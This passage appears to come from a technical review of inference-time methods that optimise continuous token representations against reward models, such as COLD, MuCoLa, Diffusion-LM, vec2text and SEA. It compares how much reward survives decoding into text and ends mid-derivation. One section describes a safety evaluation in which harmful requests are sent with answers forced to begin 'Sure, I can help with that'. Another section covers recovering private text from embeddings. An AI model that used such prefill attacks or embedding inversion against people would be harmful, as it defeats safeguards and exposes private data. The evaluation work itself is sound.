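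The techniques carry over to reward models more easily than their success rates do. Sharpening the weights and keeping the best rounded text both work with a reward model, and checking each text takes only one more evaluation. But methods that use token weights still choose the token at each position separately, which is riskier in a response of several hundred tokens than in a short prompt.

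## Can a language model or a trained decoder recover the text better?

A language model has learned which tokens go together, so it can help avoid the broken sentences that come from choosing each token separately. Several methods use a language model to turn optimised vectors into text, and others train a decoder to do this. Either can produce far more fluent text than nearest-token projection, but that text may have lost the properties that gave the vectors their reward.

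### Letting a language model limit the choice

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, optimise a sequence of logits so that the resulting text satisfies constraints, such as containing certain words. Each constraint is a differentiable score, and the energy $E$ is minus their weighted sum, so a low energy corresponds to a high reward. COLD starts from the logits of text that the language model has written and repeats this update 2,000 times:

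$$\tilde{y} \leftarrow \tilde{y} - \eta \nabla E(\tilde{y}) + \epsilon ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is random noise that shrinks during the run. This procedure is known as Langevin dynamics. The noise makes different runs end at different low-energy sequences.

Qin and colleagues found that taking the most probable token at each position could give disfluent text, because other constraints competed with the one that favoured fluency. COLD therefore decodes from left to right. At each position, the language model lists the $k$ tokens it finds most likely after the text so far, and COLD picks the one with the highest optimised logit. Suppose the list is "dog" and "cat", while the optimised logits rank "violin" first and "cat" second. COLD picks "cat". Anything that "violin" contributed to the score is lost, and the logits at later positions, which were optimised together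 with "violin", now follow "cat".

The size of $k$ sets the trade between fluency and fidelity to the optimised logits. If $k$ is 1, the language model writes its own most likely text and the optimisation has no effect. If $k$ covers the whole vocabulary, the language model has no influence on the decoding. Qin and colleagues tried values in between on a task where the method has to write a sentence connecting the beginning and the ending of a story. People rated the results on a five-point scale:

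| $k$ | Grammar | Fit with the ending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.38 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 4.27 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 4.09 | 3.09 |
| 50 | 3.95 | 3.07 |
| 100 | 3.80 | 3.03 |

The language model lists candidates using only the preceding text, so the ending affects the choice of words mainly through the optimised logits. How well the text fits the ending is therefore a rough measure of fidelity. This fit improves slightly up to $k = 10$ and then levels off, while grammar gets worse throughout. The improvement is small enough to be chance, and overall coherence stays between 2.84 and 2.94. COLD also generates several sentences and keeps one that reads well with the ending. This selection improves the fit at every $k$ and may hide some of the effect.

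In another task, the text had to include four or five given words. COLD included 4.24 of them on average, compared with 3.30 for a discrete search designed for this task, but its text had almost twice the perplexity (54.98 against 28.61). Adding the required words to the candidate lists helped COLD here, but a reward for helpfulness doesn't come with a list of words to add.

### Returning to real tokens at every step

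Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, put the language model into the energy instead of the decoder. Their method, MuCoLa, moves token embeddings by a noisy gradient step and then replaces each with the nearest real one, at every step. In preliminary experiments without this projection, most of the low-energy solutions turned out to be garbled text. The energy is

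$$E(y) = -\log P(y) + \sum_i \lambda_i \big( f_i(y) - \varepsilon_i \big) .$$

Here $P(y)$ is the probability of the text $y$ under the language model, $f_i$ measures an unwanted property, such as predicted toxicity, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the highest level allowed. The weight $\lambda_i$ grows while the text exceeds the limit and shrinks towards zero once it complies, so the method ends up optimising only for probable text.

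On the task with required words, MuCoLa included an average of 4.49 of them with a perplexity of 23.50, better than COLD on both measures. In a toxicity test with 25 continuations per prompt, an outside classifier found at least one toxic continuation for 52.0% of prompts with the plain language model and 8.8% with MuCoLa, while perplexity rose only from 25.45 to 29.92. These scores are for finished text, so the improvements are still present after decoding. But the main results for COLD and MuCoLa don't include the constraint scores just before decoding, so we can't calculate what share of the gain survived for either method.

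MuCoLa loses no reward to a final rounding step because its vectors are always real token embeddings. As in the methods that preceded PEZ, projection can undo small gradient steps, although the added noise sometimes moves a vector to a new token. The classifier also has to use the same embedding table as the language model. Kumar and colleagues trained theirs that way, but a ready-made reward model usually has its own table.

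COLD and MuCoLa are meant to sample texts with probabilities set by the energy, but neither does, as Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) show in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*. COLD samples from a distribution over continuous inputs, most of which aren't texts. MuCoLa uses only the gradients at real tokens, and two energy functions can have identical gradients there but rank the texts differently. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) also concludes that MuCoLa's projection makes it an invalid sampler. Du and colleagues computed the exact probabilities for a toy language with two tokens. COLD's distribution was far from the correct one, and MuCoLa's was close for some step sizes but never equal to it.

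### Generators with a built-in rounding step

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Diffusion-LM, which Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, developed, does this with a sequence of vectors, one per word. It learns its own word embeddings during training, along with a rounding step that gives the probability of each word $w_i$ from the final vector $x_i$ at its position:

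$$p(w \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(w_i \mid x_i) .$$

The text consists of the most probable word at each position. Perfect denoising would place every vector exactly on a word embedding, so rounding would lose nothing. In practice, the vectors did not each correspond to a single word.

Li and colleagues addressed this first in training, by having the network predict the clean word vectors at every noise level. This gave good text at all the embedding sizes they tried. Predicting the noise, the usual approach in image generation, worked with small embeddings but quickly collapsed with larger ones.

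They also changed the generation procedure, using a technique they call clamping. At step $t$, the network $f$ predicts the clean vectors, clamping replaces each with the nearest word embedding, and the model adds noise again before the next step:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha} \; \mathrm{Clamp}\big(f(x_t, t)\big) + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha} \; \epsilon .$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ sets the proportion of signal to noise. The noise gives later steps a chance to replace a wrong word. The ablation doesn't cover clamping, so the benefit of clamping is hard to judge. Li and colleagues say only that clamping at every step doesn't hurt performance much, although it may be premature in the early steps, before the model has settled on any words. According to *Reviser* (2026), the released code clamps at every step by default.

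Diffusion-LM can also follow the gradient of a classifier, much as other methods follow that of a reward model. Between denoising steps, it makes three gradient updates to increase the sum of the classifier's score and a fluency term. Li and colleagues found the fluency term important for generating fluent text. They measured success on the finished text. When they requested a particular grammatical structure, the match was 86.0% for Diffusion-LM and 17.9% for a method that reweights the next-token probabilities of an ordinary language model. When they requested particular content, the success rates were 81.2% for Diffusion-LM and 69.9% for the reweighting method.

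So gains from gradients on continuous vectors can survive rounding to text, but the conditions here were favourable. The word embeddings had only 16 dimensions for restaurant reviews and 128 for short stories. The classifier was trained on the model's own noisy vectors, and after each set of updates the denoiser moved the vectors back towards plausible text. None of these conditions holds for a reward model trained only on real tokens, whose embeddings have thousands of dimensions.

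Later work disagrees about how serious the rounding problem is. *CoDAR* attributes most of the gap between continuous and discrete diffusion language models to rounding, and replaces the word-by-word rule with a transformer that writes the text from left to right while using the whole sequence of vectors. With this decoder, the method substantially outperformed earlier latent diffusion models and was competitive with strong discrete ones. However, *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an experimental comparison, argues that small shifts in embedding space can greatly change the meaning, and that continuous diffusion may be a poor match for language. Developers have continued to work on it, and *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) lists recent versions that keep the vectors on a sphere, run the diffusion in the compressed space of a text autoencoder, or build on existing language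 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

*Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) gives a condition that such models should satisfy. If $\mathcal{E}$ encodes a text $y$ as vectors and $\mathcal{D}$ decodes vectors to text, then

$$\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(y)) = y .$$

The decoder must return the original text when given that text's encoding. This requirement determines its output only for vectors that come from real text. It can decode any other vector to any text, and re-encoding that text need not give the same vector back.

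### Recovering a text from a single vector

Search engines often represent a whole passage by one vector, called a text embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder called vec2text to recover the passage from this vector. It works in rounds:

1. An inverter network makes a first guess at the text.
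2. The embedding model embeds the guess.
3. A second network, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the guess, its embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a better guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times in the experiments.

The most thorough version also keeps several candidate texts in each round and prefers those whose embeddings are closest to the target. These are the percentages of passages that vec2text recovered word for word:

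| Embedding model | Typical length | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 0.0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 32 tokens | 0.0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Recovery depends heavily on embedding each guess. In a separate comparison with one candidate per round, a corrector that received these embeddings recovered 52.0% of passages, compared with 4.2% for one that did not.

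With several candidates, the average cosine similarity between the target and the recovered text's embedding was 0.99 in all three settings, even where only 8% of the passages were exactly right. In an example from Morris and colleagues, the guess for a sentence about a German painter had a similarity of 0.99 after two rounds but gave the wrong birthday and birthplace. They rarely saw a text with high similarity and little word overlap, so the recovered text usually keeps the general content. A reward model that checks facts could still score the original and recovered sentences very differently.

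Recovery is also sensitive to noise. Morris and colleagues trained their decoder only on clean embeddings. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number in the embedding, BLEU, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 100, fell from 80.4 to 10.3. Retrieval accuracy hardly changed (from 0.302 to 0.296), so the noisy embeddings still contained enough information to find the right documents.

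*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the best result, with 94.0% exact recovery. In the same paper, rounding the numbers in an embedding to 8 bits lowered BLEU by 24% to 68% on five collections of documents, again with almost no effect on retrieval.

Seputis and colleagues also tested decoders on clean embeddings of real text that differed from the training data. A decoder trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered 8.1% of the 81-token passages but only 4.8% of the 32-token ones, although shorter texts should be easier. The decoder trained on 32-token Wikipedia passages recovered none of 3,000 passwords. They don't have a firm explanation for either result, but both results suggest that a decoder's recovery rate may not hold even for other real text.

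Two 2026 papers extend vec2text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* applies it to newer commercial embedding models, but its data and settings are too different to compare its results directly with the 92%. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* addresses the noise problem by training on noisy embeddings and on embeddings that another network has cleaned up.

### Why high recovery rates don't carry over to optimised vectors

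A decoder can be trained on noisy embeddings because the researchers add the noise themselves and know which text each vector came from. But a vector moved along a reward gradient has no original text, so to build training pairs, someone would first have to find the text that best preserves each vector's reward, which is the problem the decoder is supposed to solve.

Exact recovery of real text is therefore a weak test. Nearest-token projection always achieves it, because every real token embedding is its own nearest neighbour, but in Akar's experiment the optimised vectors lost their entire effect when projected this way.

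Distance to the target isn't a sufficient test either, because two texts at the same distance can keep different shares of the gain. Suppose the reward rises by 10 points per unit of distance in one direction, and the optimiser moves an embedding 0.3 units that way, for a relaxed gain of 3 points. The decoder then returns a text whose embedding is 0.2 units from the target. The text keeps all 3 points if the error is at right angles to the reward direction, but only 1 point, a surviving share of 33%, if it falls 0.2 units short along that direction. The second case is a serious risk because the shift along the gradient is what distinguishes the vector from those of real texts, and a decoder trained to produce ordinary text may remove that shift as if it were an error.

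### When a vector's score belongs to a different item

Researchers who design molecules have a similar problem. In latent-space Bayesian optimisation, an autoencoder represents each molecule as a vector. A second model, the surrogate, learns to predict a molecule's score from its vector. The researchers search for a vector with a promising predicted score, decode it, and run a potentially expensive test on the resulting molecule.

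*Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes how a search can store the wrong score for a vector. The search tests a molecule $x$ and stores its score $f(x)$ with a vector $z$, but the decoder may turn $z$ into a different molecule. The surrogate is then trained on $f(x)$ when the correct score for $z$ is $f(\mathrm{Dec}(z))$. For example, molecule A may score 5 while its stored vector decodes to molecule B, which would score 2. Updating the decoder during the search can make this worse, since old vectors may then decode to different molecules.

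One solution, called recentering, is to decode the vector, test molecule B and store its score instead. This costs another test and makes little use of the score for A. *Inversion-based Latent Bayesian Optimization* (2024) keeps A's score and looks for a vector that does decode to A:

$$z_{\text{inv}} = \arg\min_{z} \mathcal{L}(z; x) ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly the decoder reproduces $x$ from $z$. This takes extra computation but no further tests. In *Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization*, the search for this vector can stop early, once the decoded molecule is close enough to the original.

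Inversion in this sense maps an item to a vector, whereas vec2text maps a vector to a text. Inversion corrects the stored data, which should improve the surrogate's predictions, but the next vector may still decode to something worse than predicted. This could also happen with a text optimiser whose starting vectors all decode perfectly.

Recentering is more practical for text than for molecules, because scoring a text takes only one pass through the reward model. An optimiser could regularly decode its vectors, score the text and continue from the text's embeddings. The relaxed reward and the text reward would then agree at every restart, unless the tokenisation changed. This would reveal any loss of reward early but might not prevent it, just as projecting during training did not help Zhang and colleagues.

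## What is left when a whole response is optimised first and decoded at the end?

Decoding a response repeatedly during optimisation shows early how much reward its text will keep. Yuan and colleagues' Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA) instead optimises the logits at every position together and decodes them into text only at the end. Its published gains are large, and they hold for finished text. But about three quarters of the main gain remains without the reward gradient, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how well the optimised reward survives decoding.

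### What SEA maximises

Best-of-N can only choose among responses that the language model samples. If one response in 1,000 is good, 64 samples include a good one about 6% of the time. Yuan and colleagues wanted a method that could start from a mediocre response and improve it.

Their target comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to earn more reward without moving too far from the original model. In the ideal solution, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

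$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\big(\alpha \, r(x, y)\big) ,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $r$ the reward and $\alpha$ the weight on the reward. Suppose the original model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second scores 1 point higher. With $\alpha = 1$, the second response's probability rises to 23%. With $\alpha = 10$, the value in the published settings for the smallest model, it rises to 99.96%.

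SEA tries to raise the logarithm of this expression without training the model. It starts from the logits of a response that the model has written, and repeats the update

$$y^{(n+1)} = y^{(n)} + \eta \, \nabla_y \Big[ \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big(y^{(n)} \mid x\big) + \alpha \, r\big(x, y^{(n)}\big) \Big] + \epsilon^{(n)} ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The first term in the brackets favours text that the original model finds probable, and the second favours reward.

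The paper prints a minus sign before $\eta$, which conflicts with its definition of the objective. The update as printed would make responses less probable and lower their reward. The measured rewards rise, so the experiments must have used ascent. The mistake may have come from COLD, which SEA builds on and whose energy has the opposite sign.

Langevin dynamics would sample from $\pi^*$ if it took enough steps and they were small enough. SEA takes only tens of steps and uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient. This makes it closer to a noisy optimiser than to a sampler, so its responses may not follow $\pi^*$ even if every step works as intended.

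### What the reward model receives

Yuan and colleagues write that SEA feeds the continuous logits directly to the reward model, but also that it uses a straight-through estimator. The second description is more specific. If the code follows it, the reward model scores only real tokens, as in PEZ, and the token at each position is the most probable one.

The logits can then change for many steps without affecting the score. Suppose the top token at some position has a logit of 12 and a better token has 9. Adam typically moves a logit by about the step size at each step, which is 0.1 on AdvBench, the set of harmful requests. If the two logits move towards each other, the better token becomes the top token after about 15 steps. Until then, the reward model receives the same token.

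Yuan and colleagues plot the reward during a run, and on AdvBench it levels off after 30 to 60 steps. Under the straight-through description, these curves would show the score of hard tokens, not a relaxed reward in the usual sense. However, they don't state whether they scored the sequence inside the optimiser or the finished response, and SEA changes the text twice between the two.

### From logits to finished text

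The first change comes from COLD's decoding rule, which limits each position to the language model's $k$ most likely tokens. Yuan and colleagues set $k$ to 10 on AdvBench and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often get false answers. They apply a similar limit during optimisation. With so few candidates, the reward gradient mostly affects which of the already likely words is picked.

Then the language model rewrites the result. SEA optimises a fixed number of positions, so a response may stop mid-sentence or repeat itself to fill the space. The model's instructions are to complete unfinished sentences and remove repetition while preserving the meaning. Only one of the two prompt versions includes the original question.

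Rewriting makes the surviving share harder to interpret. A reward model could score the text at −4 inside the optimiser, −9 after decoding and −6 after rewriting. The final score would then show a loss of only 2 points, although decoding lost 5. The rewrite may also improve responses that SEA never optimised. If rewriting alone raised the starting text from −12 to −9, only half of a rise from −12 to −6 would be due to the optimisation. A fair baseline is therefore the starting response rewritten with the same prompt, which takes one extra generation per request. Yuan and colleagues don't report this baseline.

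The detailed logit analysis includes an AdvBench example in which the token whose probability rose most at the first position was "However", which often begins a refusal after a harmful opening. Its probability rose from 0.022% to 0.26%, so ordinary sampling would still choose it only about once in 385 attempts. A shift in the logits towards safer words is therefore weak evidence of a safer text, and the finished responses need to be tested separately.

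### Results on finished responses

On AdvBench, Yuan and colleagues measured the average reward of the final responses and used a separate classifier to count harmful ones. The three "base" models in the table had already learned from example responses how to follow instructions, while the "instruct" model had also been trained on human preferences.

| Language model | Reward: start | Reward: best-of-64 | Reward: SEA | Harmful: start | Harmful: best-of-64 | Harmful: SEA |
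|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base | −12.42 | −7.16 | −5.61 | 65.96% | 43.85% | 5.58% |
| 3B base | −11.95 | −6.13 | −4.03 | 50.77% | 28.27% | 6.92% |
| 8B base | −8.10 | −4.29 | −1.83 | 14.42% | 8.85% | 3.85% |
| 1B instruct | −2.36 | −1.55 | −0.38 | 0.77% | 0.77% | 0.19% |

With the smallest base model, 343 of the 520 original responses were harmful. Best-of-64 reduced this to 228 and SEA to 29. The average rewards came from the same reward model that guided SEA, but the harmfulness classifier played no part in the optimisation, so the drop in harmful responses is more than a higher score from the reward model.

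The 83.90% reward improvement that Yuan and colleagues report for the instruct model depends on where the reward model's zero lies, which is arbitrary. The instruct model gained 1.98 points, while the smallest base model gained 6.81, which is only 55% by the same formula. Percentages are meaningful for harmful responses, where zero means there were none, but the instruct model's 75% reduction is a fall from only four responses to one.

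SEA's advantage over best-of-64 is less consistent on TruthfulQA. With the 3B base model, SEA reached a reward of −2.93, below best-of-64's −2.73. With the 1B base model, both methods gave truthful answers to 78% of questions, compared with 59% for the starting responses. With the instruct model, SEA reached 89% and best-of-64 reached 77%. These rates come from 100 questions each, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

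### Most of the gain remains without the reward gradient

Yuan and colleagues repeated the test on the 1B base model with parts of SEA removed. The share columns give the gain in text reward as a percentage of full SEA's gain. (This is not the surviving share, which would need a relaxed reward.)

| Version, four chains | AdvBench reward | Share of full gain | Harmful | TruthfulQA reward | Share of full gain | Truthful |
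|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SEA | −5.61 | 100% | 5.58% | −3.64 | 100% | 78% |
| No noise | −5.73 | 98% | 6.73% | −4.01 | 85% | 75% |
| Random starting logits | −6.33 | 89% | 4.04% | −5.11 | 41% | 70% |
| No fluency term | −6.46 | 88% | 12.69% | −3.87 | 91% | 71% |
| No reward guidance | −7.26 | 76% | 19.62% | −4.02 | 85% | 70% |

Without reward guidance, the AdvBench reward still rose by 5.16 points, which is 76% of the full gain. On TruthfulQA it rose by 2.12 of 2.50 points, or 85%. The reward gradient therefore added 1.65 points on AdvBench and 0.38 on TruthfulQA.

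Those 1.65 points mattered for safety, as 102 responses were harmful without guidance, compared with 29 for full SEA. When Yuan and colleagues used a weaker reward model for guidance, 55 were harmful, so even an imperfect gradient seems to help. The benefit on TruthfulQA is uncertain. With four chains, guidance gave eight more truthful answers, but with one chain it gave three fewer.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain seen without guidance to the random walk of Langevin dynamics, which explores many responses during a run. But exploration raises the average reward only if something then selects the better responses, and the paper doesn't describe selecting among steps. Removing the noise from full SEA also reduced the AdvBench gain by only 2%. This doesn't rule out their explanation, because noise may matter more when there is no reward gradient, and they didn't test a version with both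 removed.

At least two other explanations are possible. One is the fluency term, which still pushes the response towards text that is more probable under the language model, and such text may score better than a single random sample. The other is the decoding and rewriting at the end, which Yuan and colleagues kept in every version. On AdvBench, SEA kept at least three quarters of its gain whichever single part they removed, so either the parts can compensate for each other or much of the improvement comes from steps that all the versions share.

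The results from random starting logits make the second possibility more plausible. These logits contain nothing of the original response, yet the finished texts kept 89% of the AdvBench gain and were harmful even less often than those from full SEA. Yuan and colleagues suggest that starting from a harmful response is a disadvantage because the optimiser first has to undo it. That fits the difference between the benchmarks, because the random start did much worse on TruthfulQA, where the original answers are more useful. The same results would also be expected if the language model wrote much of the final answer itself during decoding and rewriting. The model is instructed to preserve the original meaning when rewriting, which should limit how much this step makes a harmful text safer, but a model with 1 billion parameters may not follow that instruction closely.

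### Noise, several chains and selection

The noise contributes little. The algorithm as printed draws noise with a standard deviation of 1 for every logit at every step. Over 50 steps, this would move a logit by about 7 in a random direction, while Adam could move it by about 5 along the gradient. Noise that strong should visibly affect the results, so the experiments probably used much less.

Running several chains helps more. The four chains used for the main results reached an average reward of −5.61 on AdvBench, compared with −6.84 for a single chain. The paper doesn't explain how SEA chooses one response from the four, but picking one at random would leave the average unchanged, so SEA presumably keeps the response with the highest reward. Keeping the best of four draws from a bell curve raises the average by about one standard deviation, so a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between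 chains would be enough to produce this gain.

SEA had four attempts and the starting model had one. With a single chain, SEA's gain was 5.58 points, or 82% of the published gain. The extra attempts don't explain the result without reward guidance, because a single unguided chain still reached −8.21, a gain 75% as large as that of a single guided chain. That is almost as good as the −8.07 reached on the same requests by best-of-32, which chooses the best of 32 responses by reward. Unless SEA selects among steps, the unguided chain didn't use the reward model.

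Longer optimisation hardly changed the harmful rate in a test of running time with the 8B base model:

| Method | Seconds per response | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| SEA, 1 chain, 10 steps | 4.71 | 6.73% |
| SEA, 4 chains, 10 steps | 5.82 | 4.04% |
| SEA, 4 chains, 50 steps | 9.22 | 3.85% |
| Best-of-64 | 7.32 | 8.85% |
| Best-of-128 | 11.32 | 7.11% |

The starting model gave 75 harmful responses. One chain with ten steps reduced this to 35, adding three more chains reduced it to 21, and another 40 steps reduced it to 20. The reward curves on AdvBench were still rising after ten steps, so most of the safety improvement came before the reward had levelled off. Ten steps may have been enough to change the decisive words, or decoding, rewriting and selection may have produced most of the improvement. SEA compares well with best-of-64 in running time, although with four chains it needed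 about 48 GB of memory per GPU instead of 28 GB.

### A re-test with stronger language models

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested SEA as a baseline for their own method, which uses reward gradients at only a few positions. They paired an 8-billion-parameter Llama instruct model with a strong reward model of the same size, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama instruct model with the reward model Yuan and colleagues had used for their main results.

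They tested safety by sending harmful requests and making each answer begin with "Sure, I can help with that." An attack succeeded if a safety classifier labelled the answer unsafe. They also counted refusals of harmless requests. To test helpfulness, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate responses to 150 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. They tested reasoning with two sets of multiple-choice questions.

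| Measure | 8B: untouched | 8B: best-of-64 | 8B: SEA | 3B: untouched | 3B: best-of-64 | 3B: SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 54.0% | 34.3% | 42.2% | 67.8% | 65.9% | 64.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Helpfulness score | 8.03 | 8.67 | 7.34 | 7.66 | 8.11 | 6.89 |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 84.0% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 76.0% |
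| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 44.1% | 52.5% | 49.9% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 30.7% |

With the 8B model, SEA improved safety and reasoning over the untouched model but made the responses less helpful. Best-of-64 did better than SEA on all five measures. With the 3B model, SEA was slightly safer than best-of-64, but the difference was within the variation between runs. SEA also did worse than the untouched 3B model on every measure except successful attacks. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by 8.8 points, far more than the variation of about 1 point between runs.

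The helpfulness scores have no margin of error, but a direct comparison is consistent with them. With the 8B model, Gemini chose the response from Lin and Zhang's method over the untouched model's on 57.3% of prompts and over SEA's on 64.7%.

Lin and Zhang attribute the losses to the way SEA produces text. They argue that updating all the logits directly often gives incoherent output, which the language model then has to repair. The quality of the result depends on how well the model can do this, which would explain why the 3B model had larger losses.

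Some of the examples that Yuan and colleagues selected support this. One SEA answer describes the Higgs boson as "the fundamental particle predicted but the Standard Model", and another describes reindeer as having "a natural adaptations, for the snow and ice". The untouched models' answers to the same questions have no such errors. These errors matter to a judge of overall quality but not to a classifier that looks for harmful content.

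This may also explain why SEA did so well on AdvBench. The 1B base model's original responses were mostly harmful, so replacing them with almost any harmless text was an improvement, even if some fluency was lost. Lost fluency matters more for an instruct model that already has a helpfulness score of 8.03. Yuan and colleagues did report better results on prompts from the same helpfulness dataset, where SEA had a win rate of 83.33%, compared with 66.67% for the starting responses. But they used an 8B base model, whose responses probably left more room for improvement.

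### Could the settings explain the difference?

Lin and Zhang may not have run SEA under the best conditions. Yuan and colleagues call the softmax temperature and the number of candidate tokens $k$ crucial, and they used different values for different tasks, with $k$ at 10 for safety and truthfulness and 1,000 for mathematics. Lin and Zhang report SEA's step size, number of steps and reward weight, but not its softmax temperature, a task-specific $k$ or the number of chains. If they ran one chain instead of four, SEA could not discard a bad result, while best-of-64 could discard 63 of its 64 responses.

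This reply is somewhat convincing for the comparison with best-of-64, but less so as an explanation for responses that are worse than the untouched model's. Lin and Zhang chose every baseline's settings by grid search, and their step sizes for SEA match the published ones of 0.1 for safety and 0.01 for reasoning. The 3B test also used SEA's original reward model. Even a single badly tuned chain could avoid the loss by keeping whichever of its starting and final responses scores higher, which takes two more reward evaluations. The average reward could then never fall below that of the starting text, though helpfulness still could if the reward model scored the worse response higher.

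Lin and Zhang don't report the rewards of SEA's finished responses, so it's unclear why helpfulness was lower. If the rewards also fell, decoding and rewriting probably lost the gain from optimisation. If they rose, the gain survived and the reward model gave higher scores to text that Gemini considered worse. Scoring the saved responses with the same reward models would show which happened, without running SEA again.

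## Does it help to show the reward model mixtures of tokens, real tokens or both?

SEA converts a whole optimised response into text at the end. Diffusion language models fill in a response one or a few tokens at a time, so a reward gradient can steer every step, but the reward model must score a response that is still partly blank. Tejaswi and colleagues compared filling the blanks with averaged embeddings, real tokens, and a blend of the two. The finished texts' average score over several attempts was about the same with averaged embeddings as with the blend, and lower with real tokens alone.

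### Fixing one token at a time

A masked diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and repeats three steps:

1. It reads the prompt and the row, and gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every blank.
2. It selects the blanks where its distribution has the lowest entropy, which are those it is most certain about.
3. It samples a token for each selected blank and leaves the others blank.

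A token never changes once the model has placed it. In the main experiments, responses had up to 128 tokens and the model placed one per step.

Guidance comes after the first step. The reward model scores the row with a stand-in vector at each blank, and its gradient adjusts the logits at all the blanks. Tejaswi and colleagues do this three times per step, because many more updates eventually make the text worse. The model then places a token from the adjusted distribution. At the next step it recomputes all its distributions, which discards the adjustments at the remaining blanks. A full response takes 384 reward gradients, and each group of three affects the text only through the token placed at that step.

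As in sequential rounding, the model can choose later tokens to fit earlier ones, but sequential rounding's guarantee doesn't apply because the model samples each token instead of comparing expected rewards. Placing a token usually moves the vector at that position only a little, since the model fills the position where its prediction is most certain. But the gradient also depended on the stand-ins at all the other blanks, which may be far from any real token.

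Halving the number of steps, so that the model placed two tokens at a time, lowered the reward by about twice as much as guidance raised it. In Tejaswi and colleagues' test on the RewardBench-2 prompts, the average reward fell from 1.38 to −0.90 for unguided responses and from 2.20 to 0.15 for responses guided with the blend. Guidance added 0.82 points at the slower pace and 1.05 at the faster one. A misleading reward gradient cannot explain the unguided drop, because unguided responses don't use the gradient. A likelier cause is that the model samples the two tokens independently, which can produce mismatched pairs like "New Angeles".

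### Three stand-ins for a blank

Let $q$ be the token weights at a blank, $e_{\text{soft}}$ the average embedding under those weights, and $e_{\text{hard}}$ the embedding of one token sampled from them. The simplest method feeds $e_{\text{soft}}$ to the reward model, so the gradient with respect to $q$ is exact.

Anchored Posterior Sampling (APS), from Rout, Lugmayr and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Anchoring for Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, uses real tokens and a straight-through gradient. In the version that Tejaswi and colleagues tested, the input is

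$$e_{\text{APS}} = e_{\text{soft}} + \mathrm{sg}(e_{\text{hard}} - e_{\text{soft}}) .$$

The stop-gradient function $\mathrm{sg}$ returns its input unchanged, but its derivative is set to zero. The two copies of $e_{\text{soft}}$ cancel in the value, so the reward model receives $e_{\text{hard}}$. Only one copy is outside $\mathrm{sg}$, so the gradient reaches the weights as if the input had been $e_{\text{soft}}$.

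EntRGi, the method that Tejaswi and colleagues propose, moves only part of the way to the real token:

$$e_{\text{EntRGi}} = e_{\text{soft}} + \mathrm{sg}\big(w\,(e_{\text{hard}} - e_{\text{soft}})\big), \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\log K} .$$

Here $H(q)$ is the entropy of the weights and $\log K$ is its maximum for a vocabulary of $K$ tokens. The input is close to the average where the model is certain and closer to a sampled token where it is uncertain.

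The original APS averages the embeddings and rounds the result to a valid token instead of sampling one, which avoids sampling noise. Rout and colleagues designed it mainly for images, but they also tried it on 20 prompts with Dream-7B, the diffusion language model that Tejaswi and colleagues later used. The average reward rose from 1.00 to 1.38, and the score from a separate judge model rose from 3.75 to 4.58. This is weak evidence because the test was small and they give no error bars.

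### What a straight-through gradient estimates

In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the straight-through estimator and described it as a heuristic. They wanted to train artificial neurons that randomly output 0 or 1, so they copied the gradient at a neuron's output back to its input, ignoring the random choice in between.

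Ten years later, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, worked out what the heuristic computes when it samples from several options. For one position, the true gradient of the expected text reward $F$ is

$$\nabla F = \sum_i \sum_j q_j \big( R(E_i) - R(E_j) \big) \nabla q_i .$$

On average, the straight-through gradient is the same expression with each difference in reward replaced by a linear estimate:

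$$R(E_i) - R(E_j) \;\approx\; \nabla R(E_j)^\top (E_i - E_j) .$$

The estimator measures the slope at one real token and extends it in a straight line to the other, so *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) calls it an unbiased estimator of a first-order approximation. If the reward changes linearly between tokens, the average gradient is correct.

The curve $r(e) = 1 - 4(e - 0.5)^2$, with token A at 0 and token B at 1, shows what happens otherwise. Both tokens score 0, so the true gradient of the expected reward is 0. The slope is 4 at A and −4 at B. With weight $p$ on B, the average straight-through slope is

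$$4(1 - p) - 4p = 4 - 8p ,$$

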